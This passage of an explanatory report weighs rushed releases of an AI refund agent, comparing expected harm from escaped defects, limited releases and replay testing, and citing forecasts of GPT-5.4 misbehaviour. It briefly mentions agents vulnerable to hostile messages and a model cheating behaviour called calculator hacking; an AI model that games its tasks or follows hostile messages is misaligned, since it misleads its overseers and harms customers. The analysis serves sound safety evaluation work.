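The chance of triggering a defect and the resulting loss affect these percentages only if they change under pressure. They may change, because a hurried vendor does not drop tests at random. Suppose 90 of the refund agent's 100 defects are ordinary mistakes that cost £1,000 when triggered, and testing catches 85% of them. The other ten are weaknesses to hostile messages that cost £50,000 when triggered, and testing catches 35% of them. On average 20 defects escape, as in the base case.

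Suppose the vendor now skips only its tests with hostile messages. All ten weaknesses escape, which raises the total number of escaped defects by about 18%, to 23.5. If each escaped defect has a 10% chance of being triggered, expected harm rises by 52%, from £33,850 to £51,350. A vendor that instead drops its checks for misspelt replies will release many more defects but do almost no extra harm.

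The chance that a defect will cause a failure is hard to predict even with very good data. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) predicted how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT in 20 different ways, before looking at the actual rates. Their forecasts for GPT-5.4 and two earlier models were generally within a factor of two to five. Their worst forecast was for a form of cheating they call calculator hacking, which they expected in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations and found in 35.2. For a refund agent with 2,000 requests a day, an error of that size would mean five failures a week instead of about one a month. That difference would matter much more to the retailer than a 65% rise in defects.

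### When a limited release beats a longer test

A small early release can make an agent safer if the vendor learns from it, because a trial shop never matches the retailer's real records. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes error-prone models that scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones, which implies that some harms appear only in deployment.

Suppose the vendor has five weeks left and can either continue testing or let the agent handle 5% of the retailer's requests, with a low cap on refunds and an employee checking the results. Further testing would find a third of the remaining faults. The limited release would find 60%, at a cost of £100 each. Any fault that remains will eventually cost £5,000. The expected cost of each fault is then:

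longer test: 2/3 × £5,000 = £3,333

limited release: (60% × £100) + (40% × £5,000) = £2,060

Without the cap and the employee, each fault might cost the full £5,000 even during the limited release, and the longer test would be better. In general, the limited release has the lower expected cost when

loss per fault in limited release ÷ loss per fault in full release < 1 − (share found by longer test ÷ share found by limited release)

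With these figures, the right-hand side is about 0.44, so the limited release is better if each fault it reveals costs less than about £2,200. If it reveals fewer faults than the longer test would, no cap makes it better. This comparison leaves out the employee's wages and any income from starting earlier.

Testing on real requests is a good way to find the faults that customers meet most often. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares testing on a random sample of real use with hunting for faults. In one of its examples, a program has one fault that affects one use in 1,000 and 19 that each affect one in 10,000. The testers are good at hunting for the common fault but poor at finding the others.

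| Tests | Failures per 1,000 uses after hunting for faults | Failures per 1,000 uses after testing on real use |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2.26 | 2.50 |
| 1,318 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 0.7 |

Hunting for faults is better at first, but it never finds much beyond the one large fault. Frankl and colleagues admit that the example looks contrived, and the crossing point depends entirely on how good the testers' intuitions are. A limited release handling 100 requests a day, 5% of the retailer's total, would reach 1,318 requests in about two weeks.

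In five weeks it would handle 3,500. That gives a 97% chance that a fault affecting one request in 1,000 will occur at least once, but only a 30% chance for one affecting one in 10,000. Someone also has to notice the failure. Pan and colleagues describe teams that have a language model score each output, then send the doubtful ones to experts and check a random sample of the rest. A limited release is a weaker test of hostile messages, because attackers may ignore an agent that handles 100 small refunds a day. It is also a poor way to discover that an agent reveals customers' addresses, since the retailer cannot undo even the first case.

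The benefit depends on the vendor continuing to test after release. *Postrelease Testing and Software Release Policy for Enterprise-Level Systems* (Jiang, Sarkar and Jacob, 2012) modelled custom-built business software and compared ending testing at release with continuing it afterwards. With continued testing, the best release date was earlier and the product had more undetected bugs on that date, but customers experienced fewer failures overall. A vendor that releases early and moves its engineers to the next product on launch day ships the extra bugs and doesn't fix them later.

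Replaying old requests offers some of the realism without the risk to customers. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply. When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, this method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual difficult prompts on the same categories. The refund agent's vendor could replay last year's complaints, but it would also have to recreate the order and payment systems as they were at the time. Differences between the simulated and live environments caused most of the largest errors in OpenAI's forecasts.

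### Why the calculation gives no incident rate

The number of incidents per year also depends on the number of requests. If each of the 33 escaped defects in the middle case causes one incident per million requests, a retailer with 2,000 requests a day would expect about 24 incidents a year, compared with about 15 if the vendor had not rushed the release.

An estimate for the whole market would also need the share of agents that vendors rushed, which nobody has measured. If it were 30%, and every rushed agent resembled the middle case, the average agent would have about 20% more escaped defects than if no vendor had rushed. The surveys of incidents count companies, but not their agents or tasks. Vendors that host their own agents could supply much of the missing data, because their software can log every request. They could publish rates like OpenAI's figures per 100,000 conversations, although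 those figures exclude OpenAI's business customers.
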